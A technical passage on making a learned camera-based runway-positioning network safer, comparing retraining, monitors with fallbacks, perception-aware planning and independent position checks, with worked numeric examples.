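Retraining tries to remove the perception error itself, whereas avoidance, fallbacks and cautious control leave the network unchanged. Data aggregation, the approach behind DAgger, can also train a perception network if a trusted source labels each image with the true position instead of the expert's action. A safety driver or a simulator has to prevent harm while the unfinished network steers to collect data.

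The labels need to be the true positions. If engineers used the network's own estimates instead, they would label images from a false equilibrium as perfect driving, and retraining would reinforce the error.

In the 6 m example, suppose retraining corrects the network beyond 5.5 m, where the vehicle had settled, and changes nothing else. A vehicle that starts at 4.6 m still drifts outwards to 5.65 m. The network now outputs the true offset there, so the vehicle moves to 2.8 m and then to its line. Perception is still wrong between 3 and 5.5 m, but the vehicle no longer settles where perception is wrong. The images recorded at 6 m are also now a poor test, because the retrained system rarely reaches that offset.

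Targeted retraining saves effort by adding only images from known failures. It shrank TaxiNet's tube by a fifth but made the system perform worse from some states on another runway. Chakraborty and colleagues relate this decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Their method also requires the original training data and settings, and a company that buys a finished network may not have them.

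A smaller tube does not guarantee fewer accidents, because its size counts all states equally. Suppose 3% of runs start in unsafe states, and retraining makes a fifth of those starts safe, which leaves 2.4%. If retraining also creates a tiny unsafe region where 1% of runs start, the total rises to 3.4%. Detecting this would require new closed-loop runs from realistic starting points.

A new network also makes the other safeguards outdated. Gupta and colleagues trained their monitor to recognize images that lead the old TaxiNet off the runway, and Miao and colleagues' sets describe the old network's errors. Engineers who combine the methods should therefore retrain the network first, then compute a new tube and train the monitor on it. They should run the final closed-loop test with the fallback active, because the fallback also changes which states the vehicle visits.

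When the aircraft is in a pose where the camera sees only a sliver of the runway, more data cannot help, so engineers have to add a sensor, move the camera or keep the aircraft out of that pose.

### When nobody knows where perception is poor

| Method | Needed in advance | If the poor-perception region is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-aware planning | A map of expected errors | The planner treats the region as reliable and may choose a path through it |
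| Monitor and fallback | Examples of failures and a safe alternative action | The monitor stays silent unless the images resemble known failures |
| Riskiest possible state | A set of possible true states for each output | The set may leave out the true state |
| Retraining | Images from the region with true positions | The network stays wrong there until a run reaches the region |

Of these methods, only repeated closed-loop retraining collects evidence about unknown regions in normal operation, because the network's own errors can take the vehicle there. It finds only the regions that the recorded runs reach, and the other methods can make visits to unknown regions rarer. For example, a planner that avoids a region because its map is too pessimistic never collects the images that would correct the map. Engineers should therefore start some supervised runs in states that the planner or monitor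 would normally keep the vehicle out of.

Comparing the estimated position with an independent absolute position can reveal an error without any knowledge of the region where perception is wrong. If satellite positions scatter by 1 m, a single reading is enough to detect a 6 m offset, and the average of 25 independent readings is enough to detect a 1.5 m offset, provided the satellite receiver has no systematic error at that spot.
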